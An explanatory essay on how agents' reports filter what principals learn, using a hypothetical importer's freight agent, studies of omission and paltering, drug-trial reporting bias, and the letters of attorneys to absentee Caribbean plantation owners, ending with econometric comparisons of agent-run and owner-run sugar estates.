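# How intermediaries filter what principals learn, and how far agents' reports can be trusted

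## Who reports to whom, and what can go wrong with a report?

A person who orders work usually learns how it went from the person who did it. Economists call the person or body that wants the work the principal, and the person or system that does it the agent. The principal must judge the work from a distance, while the agent knows more about it. Shareholders are principals to a company's managers, and voters are principals to the officials they elect. Plantation owners living in Britain were principals to the men who ran their Caribbean estates. Today, anyone who hands a task to an AI agent (a language model that works through several steps with tools and then reports the result) is also a principal.

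Economists have studied the relationship since the 1970s as the principal–agent problem. Much of that work is about how to pay an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whose effort she cannot see. But her decisions about pay, dismissal and further instructions all depend on what she believes has happened, and she often has little evidence except the agent's own account.

### An importer and her freight agent

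Suppose an importer in Leeds buys pottery from workshops near Porto and sells it to shops across Europe. She cannot oversee the shipments in person, so she pays a freight agent in Porto to collect the crates, book the carriers, clear customs and handle shops' complaints. He relies on a warehouse clerk to count and label the crates. In Leeds, an office manager reads the agent's emails and gives the importer a short summary on Fridays.

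The clerk, the agent and the office manager are all intermediaries, meaning people or systems that stand between the events and the principal and pass on an account of them. The carrier's tracking software is one too. Together they form a reporting chain, the sequence of intermediaries an account passes through before it reaches the principal. The agent moves the crates and also reports what happened to them, while the office manager only reports.

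The importer hired the agent because he is in Porto and knows the carriers and customs officers, which is also why he knows more than she does. She could watch him all day, but then she might as well ship the crates herself. Without watching him, she can't see what he does, such as whether he checks the packing, or know what he has heard, such as that the dockers may strike. Even if she sees that a crate of bowls has arrived broken, she still has to ask him whether the cause was careless packing or a rough crossing.

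### Ten shipments, seven of them described

Over one season the agent handles ten shipments. Seven arrive intact and three fail. He sends the importer a page that accurately describes the seven, with dates, shops and the condition of the goods, but doesn't mention the three that failed.

Suppose she does not know how many shipments there were. She has read about seven, all successful, so she would naturally estimate his success rate at 100%. But the page would look the same whether he had handled seven shipments or fifty.

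If she knows there were ten shipments, she can see that three are missing from the report. What she should conclude about them depends on why she thinks he left them out. If she believes he would have mentioned any success, she will infer that all three failed and arrive at the correct figure of 70%. If she believes he picked seven shipments at random to keep the page short, the seven good results are evidence that the other three went well too. Suppose she initially considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then puts the chance that any further shipment went well at (7 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 8/9. She would expect 7 + 3 × 8/9 successes, about 9.7 out of ten.

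If each failure leaves her owing a shop £2,000, she sets aside £6,000 on the suspicious reading, about £670 on the trusting one, and nothing if she never knew the total. So the total matters a great deal, but she also needs some idea of how he chose what to describe.

Many people fail to correct for what a report leaves out, even when they know how its contents were selected. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, adding others if needed to reach three, and hid the rest. Participants had to pass a test on this rule before they started. In one round, the four visible numbers averaged 130 and the two hidden ones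 were low. Anyone who assumed that each hidden number was 70, the middle of the three low values, would reach the true average of 110. A control group that saw the two 70s on the screen gave a median answer of 110, while participants who had to infer them gave a median of 120.

The figure of 120 combines answers from people who responded quite differently. Across the versions of the experiment with hidden numbers, about 60% of participants either corrected fully for those numbers or simply averaged what was on the screen. A line reminding participants of the numbers they could not see cut the error by about half, whereas feedback on earlier rounds made no detectable difference. This suggests that participants mostly did not think of the hidden numbers, and that mentioning the total of ten shipments once, in a contract signed last spring, may do little to help the importer. She needs a reminder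 of the three missing shipments when she reads the page. She also has to guess her agent's motive and rule, whereas Enke's computer had no motive and followed a published rule.

In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), the senders were people with a motive of their own. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were less suspicious of silence than they should have been.

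Drug trials are a real case with the same structure. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* describes how Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had 74 trials and judged 38 of them (51%) positive. A doctor reading the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. Twenty-three trials were never published, nearly all of them with negative or questionable results. Another 11 with such results were published as if the outcome were positive. The drugs' benefit looked 32% larger in the published trials. These figures are old, covering twelve drugs that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004, but they show where a missing total can come from. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* explains that companies had to register with the FDA the trials they offered as evidence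 for approval, so a count existed whether or not anyone published the results.

### Seven distortions

The table lists seven ways a report can mislead, including leaving things out. Each comes with an example of what the freight agent might write after the same season.

| Distortion | What the agent does | Example | Is every sentence true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out relevant facts | He describes seven successes and stops | Yes |
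| Selective emphasis | Includes the bad facts but gives them little room | A page on the seven, then half a line on "some breakages" | Yes |
| Aggregation | Merges cases into a total that hides a pattern | "Seven of ten arrived intact", when all three failures hit her largest customer | Yes |
| Delay | Holds a fact back until it is less useful | He reports the failures the week after she renews his contract | Yes |
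| Framing | Chooses a flattering description or comparison | "Our best season yet", when the previous one was worse | Yes |
| Substitution of source | Passes on someone else's word in place of his own observation | "The crates left in good condition", when he has only the clerk's word for it | Usually |
| Fabrication | Reports as fact something that did not happen or that nobody observed | "All ten arrived intact" | No, except by luck |

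The first five are forms of filtering, which means selecting, summarising, delaying or framing true information in a way that changes what the principal believes. Filtering need not be dishonest. The importer pays her office manager to do it, and a summary that aggregated nothing would be no use to her.

Substitution of source is harder to classify. If the crates left in good condition, the agent's sentence is true, but the importer wrongly infers from it that the agent looked. If the agent had written "I inspected the crates", that would have been fabrication, even if every bowl was whole. Checking the bowls would not reveal the problem, because a sentence can be true even when its writer had no grounds for it.

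Psychologists have a word for misleading someone with true statements. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, distinguish paltering from lying by omission, which is passive, and from lying by commission, which uses false statements. Their example is a recruiter with only one suitable candidate, who tells her that more than a hundred people applied and that he interviewed the ten strongest. In their negotiation studies, people who paltered did about as well as people who lied outright and found their behaviour easier to justify. Their targets, on learning the truth, judged the two about equally harshly. An agent who wants to mislead therefore has little need to fabricate anything. (Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, later faced allegations of data fabrication over other work. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her collaborators record who handled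 the data, three of the other four authors state that she helped collect data for one pilot study only, and the fourth answered that he did not know.)

American securities law draws a similar line. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of around 3%. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping body adopted a cap of 0.5%, to apply by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers had contracted for less storage, its share price fell 41% and an investor sued. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission cannot support a private claim under the anti-fraud rule at issue, but that a half-truth can, meaning a statement that is true as far as it goes but lacks a critical qualification. In Justice Sotomayor's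 example, quoted by SCOTUSblog, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he says nothing to his parents and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

The agent's page about seven shipments is, by that standard, closer to the dessert. If he had sent nothing, the importer would at least have known she was waiting for news.

An agent who is asked a direct question can no longer rely on omission. Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which people sold a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who did not ask directly never heard about the fault. Sellers who were asked directly were far more likely to admit it, though some lied. If the importer asks "How many failed?", the agent has to give the number, visibly dodge the question or tell a lie that she might later catch.

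### Interest, capacity and honest error

The importer now knows that three shipments are missing from the page, but she does not know why. At least three different causes would have produced the same page.

The agent may gain from the gap, perhaps because the principal pays a bonus for a clean season or because his contract is up for renewal. This is loss through interest, and the remedy has to change either what he gains or whose word she depends on. She can stop tying the bonus to his own account, or she can order an audit, in which someone other than the author checks the report against the facts. If she only asked him for a longer report, he would just write more about the seven.

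Or he may have sent a full account, and the office manager, who had to cover thirty suppliers in one summary, kept only the first paragraph. This is loss through capacity, which happens because no one can pass on everything. Bonuses and penalties do little here, because nobody gained from the cut and there is no bad motive to correct. It helps to decide in advance which facts every summary must include (the number sent, the number failed, any loss above £1,000) and to keep the full record where she can open it.

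Information lost to limited capacity can still bias a report. Enke points out that news outlets, short of space, cover terror attacks but never the days without one. An office manager with the same habit would report the three failed shipments and leave out the seven successful ones. The importer would then read only about failures, and might dismiss an agent who had delivered 70% of the shipments.

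In the last version, the clerk mislabelled three crates, and the tracking system never assigned them to the principal's account. The agent described every shipment he could see, so his error was honest. Changing his bonus or asking for a longer summary will not fix this kind of error. The principal needs a second count at the warehouse door, or a routine that compares crates collected with crates delivered. If she fines the agent for the clerk's mistake, she turns a problem of error into a problem of interest, because he then has a reason to keep quiet about the next one.

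A single one-page report will rarely show the principal whether its faults come from the agent's interest, error or limited capacity, but a series of reports might. Mistakes that favour the agent season after season point to interest, mistakes in both directions point to error, and gaps that close when she allows longer reports point to capacity. These patterns are only clues, partly because the causes mix. For example, an agent who must keep his report to one page and wants his contract renewed is likely to cut what reflects badly on him.

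### Good work and good reports

In every version of the story so far, the agent delivered seven shipments out of ten, and only the importer's beliefs about his work changed. His performance and the accuracy of his report are separate, and either can be good while the other is bad.

Suppose she has a second agent, in Valencia, who delivers nine shipments out of ten and reports all ten, including a photograph of the broken one. Judged on their reports, the Porto agent has a success rate of 100% and the Valencia agent 90%. If she uses these figures to award next year's contract, she will choose the worse agent, and both men will learn that she rewards reports that leave out failures.

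An agent can also do good work and report it badly. If the agent delivers everything but sends only a list of invoice numbers, she may spend a week on the telephone looking for goods that arrived long ago. A clear report of bad work is often more useful to her. If the Porto agent had written that three shipments failed and that the same carrier had handled all three, she could have changed carriers before the next season.

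To judge both his performance and his report, she needs facts that do not come from him. Suppose she takes the list of ten shipments and calls the shops. She learns that seven of the ten succeeded, which measures his performance. She can also grade his report, which needs two scores. He gets 100% for accuracy, because he was right about all seven shipments he described, but 0% for disclosure, because he mentioned none of the three failures she needed to hear about.

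## How did absentee owners learn what happened on their Caribbean plantations?

Between about 1750 and 1838, many owners of sugar plantations in Britain's Caribbean colonies lived in Britain. These absentee owners directed their plantations from across the Atlantic and learned what happened there mainly from the men they paid to manage the work. Enslaved Africans and their descendants planted and cut the cane, crushed it in mills and boiled the juice into sugar for export. Slavery in these colonies ended in 1834, but the "apprenticeship" that replaced it kept people working for their former owners until 1838.

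### From the cane field to the owner's desk

On a Jamaican estate, enslaved foremen called drivers led the gangs in the field, and white bookkeepers supervised them. Despite their title, the bookkeepers kept no books, and some could hardly read or write, according to *The Mountravers Plantation Community*, a study of a plantation on the island of Nevis. The job paid little. In 1786 an absentee planter tried to recruit the poet Robert Burns, then a failing farmer, for the job at a reported £30 a year, according to the University of London Press chapter *Jamaica*.

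The bookkeepers answered to an overseer, who lived on the estate and ran it day to day. In Nevis and Demerara this man was called the manager, and "overseer" meant his assistant. The overseer reported to the attorney, who held the owner's legal authority, made the commercial decisions and often hired the overseer. The attorney then wrote to the owner in Britain. Attorneys were often planters or merchants with business of their own, and some lived far from the estates they described. Much of what they wrote about the fields therefore came from the overseer.

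The owner's second source was the merchants who received and sold his sugar in London. They could tell him what had arrived and what it had sold for, but they saw only the casks and could not observe the plantation itself.

Letters crossed the ocean by sailing ship. A slave rising began in Demerara, now part of Guyana, on 18 August 1823, and the news reached England towards the end of September, according to *Sir John Gladstone and the Debate over the Amelioration of Slavery* (2018). At five or six weeks each way, an owner who asked a question could expect to wait about three months for the answer. Some letters never arrived. The Postal Museum, which holds dozens of letters from Jamaican plantation managers, explains that writers often sent important ones in duplicate. British Online Archives' *Correspondence with agents and others, 1790-1854* describes how Henry Goulburn's correspondents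 in Jamaica frequently sent a copy of each letter with the next one, and French attacks on British shipping gave them good reason to do so. These copies helped when a letter was lost, but they couldn't tell the owner anything the writer had left out.

### What attorneys earned, and what that rewarded

Most attorneys took a commission on the sugar they shipped. Some received an annual fee, and some did the work as a favour.

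An attorney paid by commission received a share of the crop's value but bore none of the cost of producing it. Suppose he earns 5% of the value of the sugar he ships (the figures are invented), and he ships an extra £1,000 of sugar by driving the workers harder. The owner then spends £1,500 on replacing cattle and buying people to replace those who died, and this calculation counts the deaths only as part of that expense. The attorney gains £50, and the owner, after paying that commission, loses £550.

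Salaried attorneys and managers did not gain directly from a bigger crop. On Lady Stapleton's estate in Nevis in 1828, the attorney received £200 a year and the manager £330, both in local currency. But salaried men still had to keep their jobs, and the crop was what the owner could see. In *The Condition of the Slaves on the Sugar Plantations*, Sheridan (2002) describes an 1833 speech to the House of Commons by Lord Howick, an abolitionist Member of Parliament and former under-secretary for the colonies. Howick said that distant owners knew more about their profits than about the welfare of the enslaved, so attorneys and overseers competed over "who shall produce the largest crops at the smallest expense".

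It is awkward to demand fuller accounts from a friend who is working for nothing. John Pretor Pinney, who owned Mountravers, expected friends to act for him without pay and was peeved when one of them raised the subject of money. Other owners repaid their attorneys by looking after the attorneys' children at school in England. Replacing a friend who did this work was not easy either. One planter complained in 1772 that any industrious man in the West Indies already had enough business of his own.

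An attorney or overseer could also make money beyond his agreed pay by hiring his own workers out to the estate, selling it supplies or using its land. John Luffman, an engraver who wrote from Antigua in the 1780s, accused managers of using plantation land and labour to grow vegetables. Luffman disliked the island and may have been unfair, but a garden like that would not have appeared in the sugar accounts.

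### The owner's papers

Along with letters, an owner might receive several kinds of account. Each contained different information, and some were much easier to check than others.

| Document | What the owner could learn from it | What its author could leave out | What the owner could check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney's letter | Weather, crop prospects, shipments, local politics | Anything that reflected badly on the attorney or overseer | Later letters, other correspondents, visitors |
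| Crop account | How much sugar and rum the estate made, and where it went | How hard people had worked to make it; produce sold privately | Shipping papers; weights and prices in London |
| Expense account | Supplies, hired labour, wages, taxes | Whether the price was fair and who the seller was | Invoices for goods sent from Britain; costs on other estates |
| Work journal | Daily tasks, sickness, deaths | Punishments, extra hours, the reasons behind an illness | An inspection on the spot |
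| List of enslaved people | Names, condition, births, deaths | Why people had died and whether anyone could have prevented it | Earlier lists; from the 1810s, government registers |

An owner could most easily verify the quantity of sugar shipped, on which the attorney earned his commission. The ship's captain signed a bill of lading, a receipt for the cargo, and the attorney sent an invoice of weights. The weights mattered because sugar travelled in hogsheads, large casks of no standard size. The London merchants could compare both documents with what came off the ship.

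An absentee owner depended on lists and journals written by his own employees to learn how his workers were, since nothing weighed in London could show him this. Government registers gave him an outside count, although their figures also came from the estates.

### Simon Taylor's letters from Jamaica

Simon Taylor was in his mid-twenties when he began writing to Chaloner Arcedekne, who had also gone to Eton. Arcedekne owned Golden Grove, a sugar estate in eastern Jamaica, and had just left the island for England. Wood's edition, *The Letters of Simon Taylor of Jamaica to Chaloner Arcedekne, 1765-1775*, includes the first letters, which date from the spring of 1765.

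On 26 March, Taylor reported that everything at Golden Grove was very well. He had not been there recently, but he made clear that he was repeating what the overseer, John Kelly, had told him, and he promised to go and look. This is better practice than that of the freight agent, who passes off his clerk's word as his own.

In April Taylor spent three days at the estate. He wrote that it had not lost a mule or a steer since the harvest began, and that the enslaved people were happy. Arcedekne could have checked the claim about the animals against the next stock list, but Taylor gave no grounds for the claim about the people, so Arcedekne could not check it.

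Taylor wrote that letter in a hurry on 16 April because a captain was about to sail. Within days, a flood had put nearly the whole estate under water. The letter was already at sea, so although nobody had misled him, Arcedekne would have read about a promising crop weeks after the flood had spoiled it.

The next account also came from Kelly. It reported five bridges and all the small livestock lost, two steers drowned, and two mules and seven cattle missing. It even mentioned a white man from another estate who had nearly drowned in his sleep, but it mentioned no enslaved person at Golden Grove. Taylor promised a fuller report by another ship, so perhaps nobody had died, or perhaps nobody had yet counted the dead. Like the importer with her three missing shipments, Arcedekne could not tell which.

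The sugar left a much clearer record. By 18 April Taylor had shipped 150 hogsheads on three ships, with weights and bills of lading for Hilton & Biscoe, a merchant house in London, so Arcedekne could ask the firm about each cask. Another ten hogsheads had sold in Jamaica for 33 shillings a hundredweight, and for that price he had only Taylor's word. There is no sign that Taylor misreported it, but a dishonest attorney could have hidden something most easily in local sales.

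Taylor was less exact in counting people than in counting casks. In March he thought Malcolm Laing, a merchant who helped with Arcedekne's affairs, had sent twelve women to the estate. Three weeks later he found that the number was twenty-four and corrected the figure himself, which suggests an honest mistake.

Kelly also advised Taylor to hire extra workers so that the harvest would not run late. Taylor agreed and told him to hire them as cheaply as he could, but did not tell Arcedekne whose workers Kelly might hire. Wood notes that Kelly owned a jobbing gang, a group of enslaved people whom he hired out to other estates. Kelly's advice may well have been right, since Taylor had suffered from late planting on his own land. But an owner in England would have wanted to know that Kelly supplied hired labour as well as recommending it.

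Taylor's later letters discuss sickness, mostly where it affects labour. In a 1781 extract that the University of Southampton prints, he wrote that to work new captives hard at once "only breakes their hearts". The editor sees a callous disregard for enslaved people in Taylor's response to that year's hurricane, in which he complained at length about the planters' hardships.

By 1788 Taylor was also answering the campaign against the slave trade. In a letter to Arcedekne, he argued that if planters treated enslaved people as badly as the abolitionists claimed, those people would already have cut the planters' throats. Fear of reprisals would explain the absence of a revolt just as well. Taylor also promised in the letter to send a detailed plan of the estate. The University of Southampton's *Simon Taylor to Chaloner Arcedeckne, 29 May 1788* takes this as a sign that Arcedekne was interested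 in how his property was run.

Arcedekne would have found it harder, as time went on, to get a second opinion about his attorney. Taylor called managing other people's estates "profitable" though "troublesome", and his own estates made him richer still. At his death in 1813 he left personal property worth £806,337, including more than 2,200 enslaved people, according to Petley (2014), in *Plantations and Homes*. In 1806 the governor of Jamaica complained that some members of the island's assembly were financially dependent on Taylor. Anyone who made enquiries about him might have been asking his debtors. (Whether attorneys of this kind also harmed the estates' output is a separate dispute, to which Higman, in *Plantation Jamaica*, brings Taylor's record at Golden Grove.)

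### John Gladstone and Frederick Cort

In 1812 John Gladstone, a Liverpool merchant, Member of Parliament and father of the future prime minister, bought a half share in Success, a plantation in Demerara. He took full ownership four years later and then acquired six more plantations in the colony. He never visited any of them, and almost everything he heard about them came from his attorney, Frederick Cort.

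Shortly before the rising of August 1823, Gladstone pressed Cort for information about conditions at Success and elsewhere. According to Sheridan, Cort replied that punishment was seldom necessary, that the enslaved people earned good money by selling surplus food from their plots, and that they were generally happy and contented. That May, Gladstone had also sent new rules that prohibited whipping women, barred drivers from carrying whips in the fields, and required lighter work for pregnant women. *Sir John Gladstone and the Debate over the Amelioration of Slavery* discusses the work of the historian Christa Dierksheide, who says Cort resisted putting such measures into practice.

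On 18 August the revolt broke out at Success itself, led chiefly by Jack Gladstone, an enslaved cooper on the estate. About 13,000 people from 37 estates took part, believing that Parliament had granted them rights which their masters were withholding. About 250 of them were killed in the fighting or hanged. The revolt contradicts the description "happy and contented". It does not prove that Success was harsher than its neighbours, since the rumour about Parliament had spread through the colony and Jack's father was head deacon of a chapel next door that drew large congregations.

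Cort gave Gladstone another explanation, saying that people in the colony blamed the rising on Gladstone's own leniency and support for missionaries. This put the fault in the owner's orders rather than in the management of the estate, which was Cort's responsibility.

Missionaries provided a second channel. John Smith, the missionary at the chapel, wrote in his journal in 1817 that people from Success had complained to him of excessive labour and very severe treatment. The London Missionary Society later published the entry. In December 1824 Gladstone wrote to William Hankey, an official of the society, that the charge was false because he had ordered kind treatment and his attorney and manager had strictly followed his orders. He was relying on the word of the agents accused in the complaint. Hankey replied that the society had printed the passage in Gladstone's defence, to show how little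 an absent owner could control the men who acted for him. The society's secretary also tried to warn Gladstone that Cort had deceived him, but Gladstone kept Cort for about four more years.

Meanwhile Gladstone was passing the favourable picture on to the British public. In the autumn of 1823 he argued about slavery in the Liverpool newspapers with James Cropper, a fellow merchant and an abolitionist. He told readers that night work was now unknown in Demerara, that the sick had able medical care and that people received more plantains than they could eat. He had seen none of this himself and was acting as another intermediary between the plantations and British readers.

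Robertson Gladstone, his second son, finally went to inspect the estates and stayed from November 1828 to March 1829. He judged Cort an idler and a deceiver who had mismanaged one estate after another, and Cort lost his post.

Robertson's inspection of Success shows what a visit could add to a letter. In September 1828, Cort wrote to John Gladstone of continuing sickness on the estate, but added that the deaths had been "confined to useless Invalids and two children". That may have been accurate, but Robertson read the estate's journal entries for most of 1828 and found that dysentery accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths. He went with Cort to the trench that supplied the drinking water and saw that it was thick with earth and plant matter. At Vreedenhoop, another Gladstone estate, people drank rainwater from a tank and very few died of dysentery. The dirty water was therefore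 the likely cause of the dysentery at Success.

Even so, Robertson concluded that the enslaved people were contented and happy. Sheridan thinks the attorney and managers probably deceived him. Such visitors usually stayed in the great house, where household servants were on their best behaviour, while field workers who complained risked severe punishment after the guest left. This is plausible, but Robertson had been sharp enough to catch Cort out over the water. He may have expected the enslaved people to be contented and seen no conflict between that and the death record. He also wrote up the dysentery findings from Vreedenhoop, whose manager, John MacLean, then got Cort's job.

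MacLean's letters were much like Cort's. In October 1828 he reported two deaths of old and incurably ill people who "cannot be considered a loss to the estate". The following March he described a fall in numbers at Vreedenhoop as "only Numerical", because no healthy worker had died. From late 1828 to mid-1832, the enslaved population there fell from 562 to 472.

### Inspectors and relatives

An owner could also send someone from outside the family, as James Adam Gordon, whose family had long owned land in Antigua, appears to have done. The Government Art Collection's *John Johnson* records that Johnson was in Antigua in 1824, surveying estates that had once belonged to James Brebner-Gordon. By 1836 James Adam Gordon owned one of the family's estates there, Lavingtons, according to Electric Scotland. Johnson's reports survive in Kansas, catalogued by the Kenneth Spencer Research Library as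 *J. Johnson manuscript reports relating to Mr. Gordon's estates in the Caribbean*. Hamilton College Library lists a similar title, *Reports relating to Mr. Gordon's Estates in the West Indies, 1821*, dated three years before the survey. None of these records names who sent Johnson, but the reports' titles suggest it was Gordon.

A survey like this gave the owner a written account by someone other than the resident manager. Johnson's independence is harder to judge, because the Government Art Collection describes him as an attorney too. A working attorney would know where to look for neglect, but he might be slow to condemn methods he used himself.

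Owners sometimes learned the truth from a guest. William Vassall, an American loyalist living in Clapham, near London, owned the Green River plantation in Jamaica. Until his nephew Samuel Borland visited him in August 1790, Vassall believed that his overseer, a Mr Napier, was attentive to business and kind to the sick. Borland hesitated when asked about Napier, but after Vassall pressed him hard, he said that Napier drank, was morose the next day and punished people severely for slight faults. University of New Brunswick's *It is unpardonable in an overseer to be a hard punisher* draws the story from Vassall's letter books. Borland had been more guarded in Jamaica when John Graham, who managed the plantation, asked him similar questions. He spoke freely only in England, where he could talk to the owner in person and outside the plantation's reporting chain.

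### What enslaved people could not report

Enslaved people knew the most about a plantation but had almost no way to tell its owner anything. Most could not write to him, and in Demerara the authorities forbade the missionary John Smith to teach his congregation to read. If they complained on the estate, the complaint went to the men it accused or to people who worked for those men.

From 1826 Demerara had a Protector of Slaves, an official meant to safeguard them, and a new law required estates to record punishments. But complaints often went unanswered, and the Protector wrote in 1832 that he was "desperately unpopular". His records went to the government in London, where Howick used them to show that punishments had become more frequent and more severe, but an owner who relied on his attorney's letters might never have seen these records.

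Owners did receive counts of births and deaths. An 1825 sheet from the Perrins estate in Jamaica, now at The Postal Museum, is headed "Increase and Decrease of Stock". It lists the births and deaths of enslaved people on one side and those of livestock on the other. An owner could use such a sheet to calculate whether his workforce was shrinking, but he could not learn from it what had killed anyone or what the survivors would have told him.

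Population totals could still damage owners once people outside the reporting chain had them. Cropper argued in 1823 that the falling slave population proved ill-treatment. Gladstone blamed the surplus of African men over African women and predicted natural growth once the numbers evened out. By 1829, men outnumbered women on Demerara's sugar estates by less than 5% of the enslaved population, but in the three years to May 1832 those estates recorded 5,573 deaths and 2,828 births. Gladstone's son William, defending his father in Parliament, pointed out that many people at Vreedenhoop had been old or infirm when his father acquired it. Old age cannot explain much of the colony's record, though. The demographer George Roberts calculated from the registers for 1820–32 that the average length of life was under 23 years and that half of all those born had died by the age of 15.

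Enslaved people who appear as individuals in managers' letters are often there because they resisted. In 1826 Charles Lewsey, who ran estates for Sir Henry FitzHerbert, wrote to him about handing out the yearly cloth. The workers thanked Lewsey and hoped for more next year. He told them that if sugar did not sell better, their master would have to sell half of them to pay his taxes. A woman named Nancy Brown, whose own account does not survive, threw her cap in the air, and Lewsey had her locked in what he called the "dark Hole". He told FitzHerbert all this without embarrassment, presumably because he expected approval.

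The surviving archives are also weighted toward managers' accounts. The Taylor family's papers alone contain 12 letterbooks and about 1,400 letters, according to AIM25's *Taylor family of Jamaica*. Historians therefore know far more about what managers wrote than about what they left out, much as the owners did. The Postal Museum suggests reading such letters "against the grain", by asking who wrote them, for what purpose and whom they excluded. That helps with Nancy Brown, whose act Lewsey recorded, but it cannot recover a punishment that nobody wrote down. Modern editors can leave out still more. Wood's edition prints Taylor's letters in full but omits the periodic lists he sent Arcedekne describing the enslaved people at Golden Grove.

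### Reasons not to ask

Some owners had reasons not to investigate further. A closer look at an estate might force them to accept a smaller crop or dismiss an attorney who would be hard to replace. From 1823, the abolitionist campaign added a public risk. An owner who relied on his attorney's letters could say in good faith that the people he enslaved were well treated, but he could no longer say so if he sent an inspector and received a damning report.

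Owners seldom wrote down why they had not asked something, so their motives mostly have to be inferred. Not all of them avoided difficult questions. Vassall pressed his nephew until he answered, and in another letter he asked Graham why the people at Green River suffered more from sores than those on any other estate. Gladstone's case is more ambiguous. He asked about the treatment of the enslaved and gave orders to improve it, so he was probably not determined to remain ignorant. But he relied on his attorney, Cort, for answers, and when the missionaries gave him a different one, he defended Cort against them. He may have sincerely trusted Cort, but that trust was also convenient, because Success was profitable and Gladstone had already told the newspapers that all was well.

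## Did absentee owners lose by depending on agents?

John Gladstone's attorney deceived him for years, but his estate, Success, was still profitable. An owner could evidently avoid bankruptcy while knowing very little about his estate, but he might have earned more by running it himself. Historians have argued for a century about whether owners lost money by staying away. The best evidence comes from the colony of St Vincent and the Grenadines, where agents produced about as much sugar as resident owners did. This answers only part of the question, because an agent could maintain sugar production while overspending, stealing or working people to death.

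### The curse of the Caribbean

Complaints about absentees and their agents began long before slavery ended. *‘The Curse of the Caribbean’?* (Smith and Forster, 2018) traces them to Edward Long, who published a history of Jamaica in 1774. Long thought resident planters paid closer attention to their estates, and complained that one attorney might represent six or eight owners in Britain. He was not a neutral source, since he was setting out the Jamaican assembly's case for taxing absentees more heavily. Later critics also blamed absentees for bad government. According to *The West Indies in 1837*, the "mercenary agency" that looked after private estates also made the colonies' laws and did most of the work of administering them.

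The historians Frank Pitman (1927) and Lowell Ragatz (1931) linked absentee ownership to neglect and old-fashioned farming. Eric Williams made the charge famous in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), where he called absentee landlordism the curse of the Caribbean.

Examples of badly managed absentee estates are easy to find. Hugh Perry Keane, who owned an estate on St Vincent, complained of its "villainous mismanagement" and went there twice to improve it. James Adam Gordon, who seems to have sent John Johnson to Antigua, also owned Fairhall on St Vincent. In 1824 a visiting attorney inspected it for him and sharply criticised its management. But Smith and Forster point out that these are only two estates, and that historians who collected such stories for St Vincent also found bad managers among resident planters. Owners also had more reason to write about a bad manager than about a good one.

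From the 1960s, revisionists such as Douglas Hall and J. R. Ward replied that absenteeism had many causes and effects. Some absentees were progressive farmers, and estates under agents stayed profitable. Other historians added that a sugar estate was so large and complicated that it needed professional managers and proper accounts wherever its owner lived. These arguments give good reason to doubt that absenteeism ruined estates in general, but they don't rule out losses, since a profitable estate might have made more with its owner in charge.

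Higman gave the revision its strongest support in *Plantation Jamaica* (2005), drawing on attorneys' letters, estate papers and slave registers. His two main cases were Simon Taylor's management of Golden Grove and Isaac Jackson's of Montpelier just after slavery. He argued that attorneys served owners well because they had professional reputations to protect and contracts that rewarded good work. According to Smith and Forster's 2013 working paper, he also doubted whether most absentees could have matched their attorneys' performance. In his account, attorneys kept output high by forcing more labour out of the enslaved, and so "squeezed the maximum possible product from the system and the people it oppressed".

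Gosse disagrees with Higman in *Abolition and Plantation Management in Jamaica*, describing falling production and productivity there between 1807 and 1838, despite new steam engines on many estates. Gosse partly blames the planters' failure to replace a confused management structure. But a decline across the whole island cannot show whether agents did worse than resident owners.

### Estates that outlived slavery

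Comparing estates run by agents with estates run by their owners requires records of both. Most research has used Jamaican sources, which contain little about plantations that owners ran themselves. Higman could not measure productivity directly, so he looked at which estates stayed in business after slavery. Jamaican estates managed by absentees' attorneys in 1832 were less likely than other estates to have failed by 1847.

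Higman himself recognized that this evidence is flawed, because most of the abandoned estates with resident owners had small workforces and stood in marginal areas, while attorneys ran estates on the best sites. An estate with 300 workers on good soil would probably have outlasted one with 40 workers on a dry hillside, whoever managed them. Most of those failures also came after slavery had ended, when planters had to find and pay their workers, so they are a poor guide to management under slavery.

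### Comparing each estate with itself

The records that Jamaica lacked exist for St Vincent and the Grenadines, which in most years between 1805 and 1829 was the second-largest sugar producer in the British West Indies after Jamaica. Planters had to declare their crops each year for a local tax and file slave registers, which the authorities used to enforce the ban on the transatlantic slave trade. Whoever filed a register had to state whether he was the owner, an attorney, an executor or something else. Smith and Forster matched the two sets of records for 108 sugar estates, which gave them 1,454 yearly observations between 1814 and 1829.

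Estates run by agents averaged 193 hogsheads of sugar a year, compared with 144 for those run by resident owners. When Smith and Forster adjusted for the year and for the estate's parish or island, the gap was still about 45 hogsheads, or roughly 30 tons. Better management may not explain this gap, because the agents also had more workers, an average of 191 enslaved people per estate compared with 162, and perhaps better soil.

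Suppose one estate has rich soil and makes 200 hogsheads a year whoever runs it, while another has poor soil and always makes 100. An agent runs the rich estate for ten years. The owner of the poor one runs it for five years, then hands it to an agent for five more. The agents average 167 hogsheads a year and the owner averages 100, although the choice of manager made no difference to either crop. Comparing the poor estate before and after the handover gives the right answer, since it made 100 hogsheads a year in both periods.

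Smith and Forster made this kind of comparison for all the estates at once, using a method called fixed effects. Their basic model was:

output = γ × agent + estate + year + remainder

Here "agent" is 1 in a year when an agent ran the estate and 0 when the owner did. The "estate" term is a separate constant for each property, which accounts for its soil, altitude and anything else that stayed the same. The "year" term accounts for whatever affected all the estates together, such as a bad season. After these adjustments, γ (gamma) is the average difference between an estate's output under an agent and under its owner.

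The estimate of γ depends on estates whose management switched between owner and agent. Throughout the period, agents ran 49 of the 108 estates and owners ran 13. Of the other 46 estates, 27 passed from owner to agent, eight passed from agent to owner, and 11 switched more than once.

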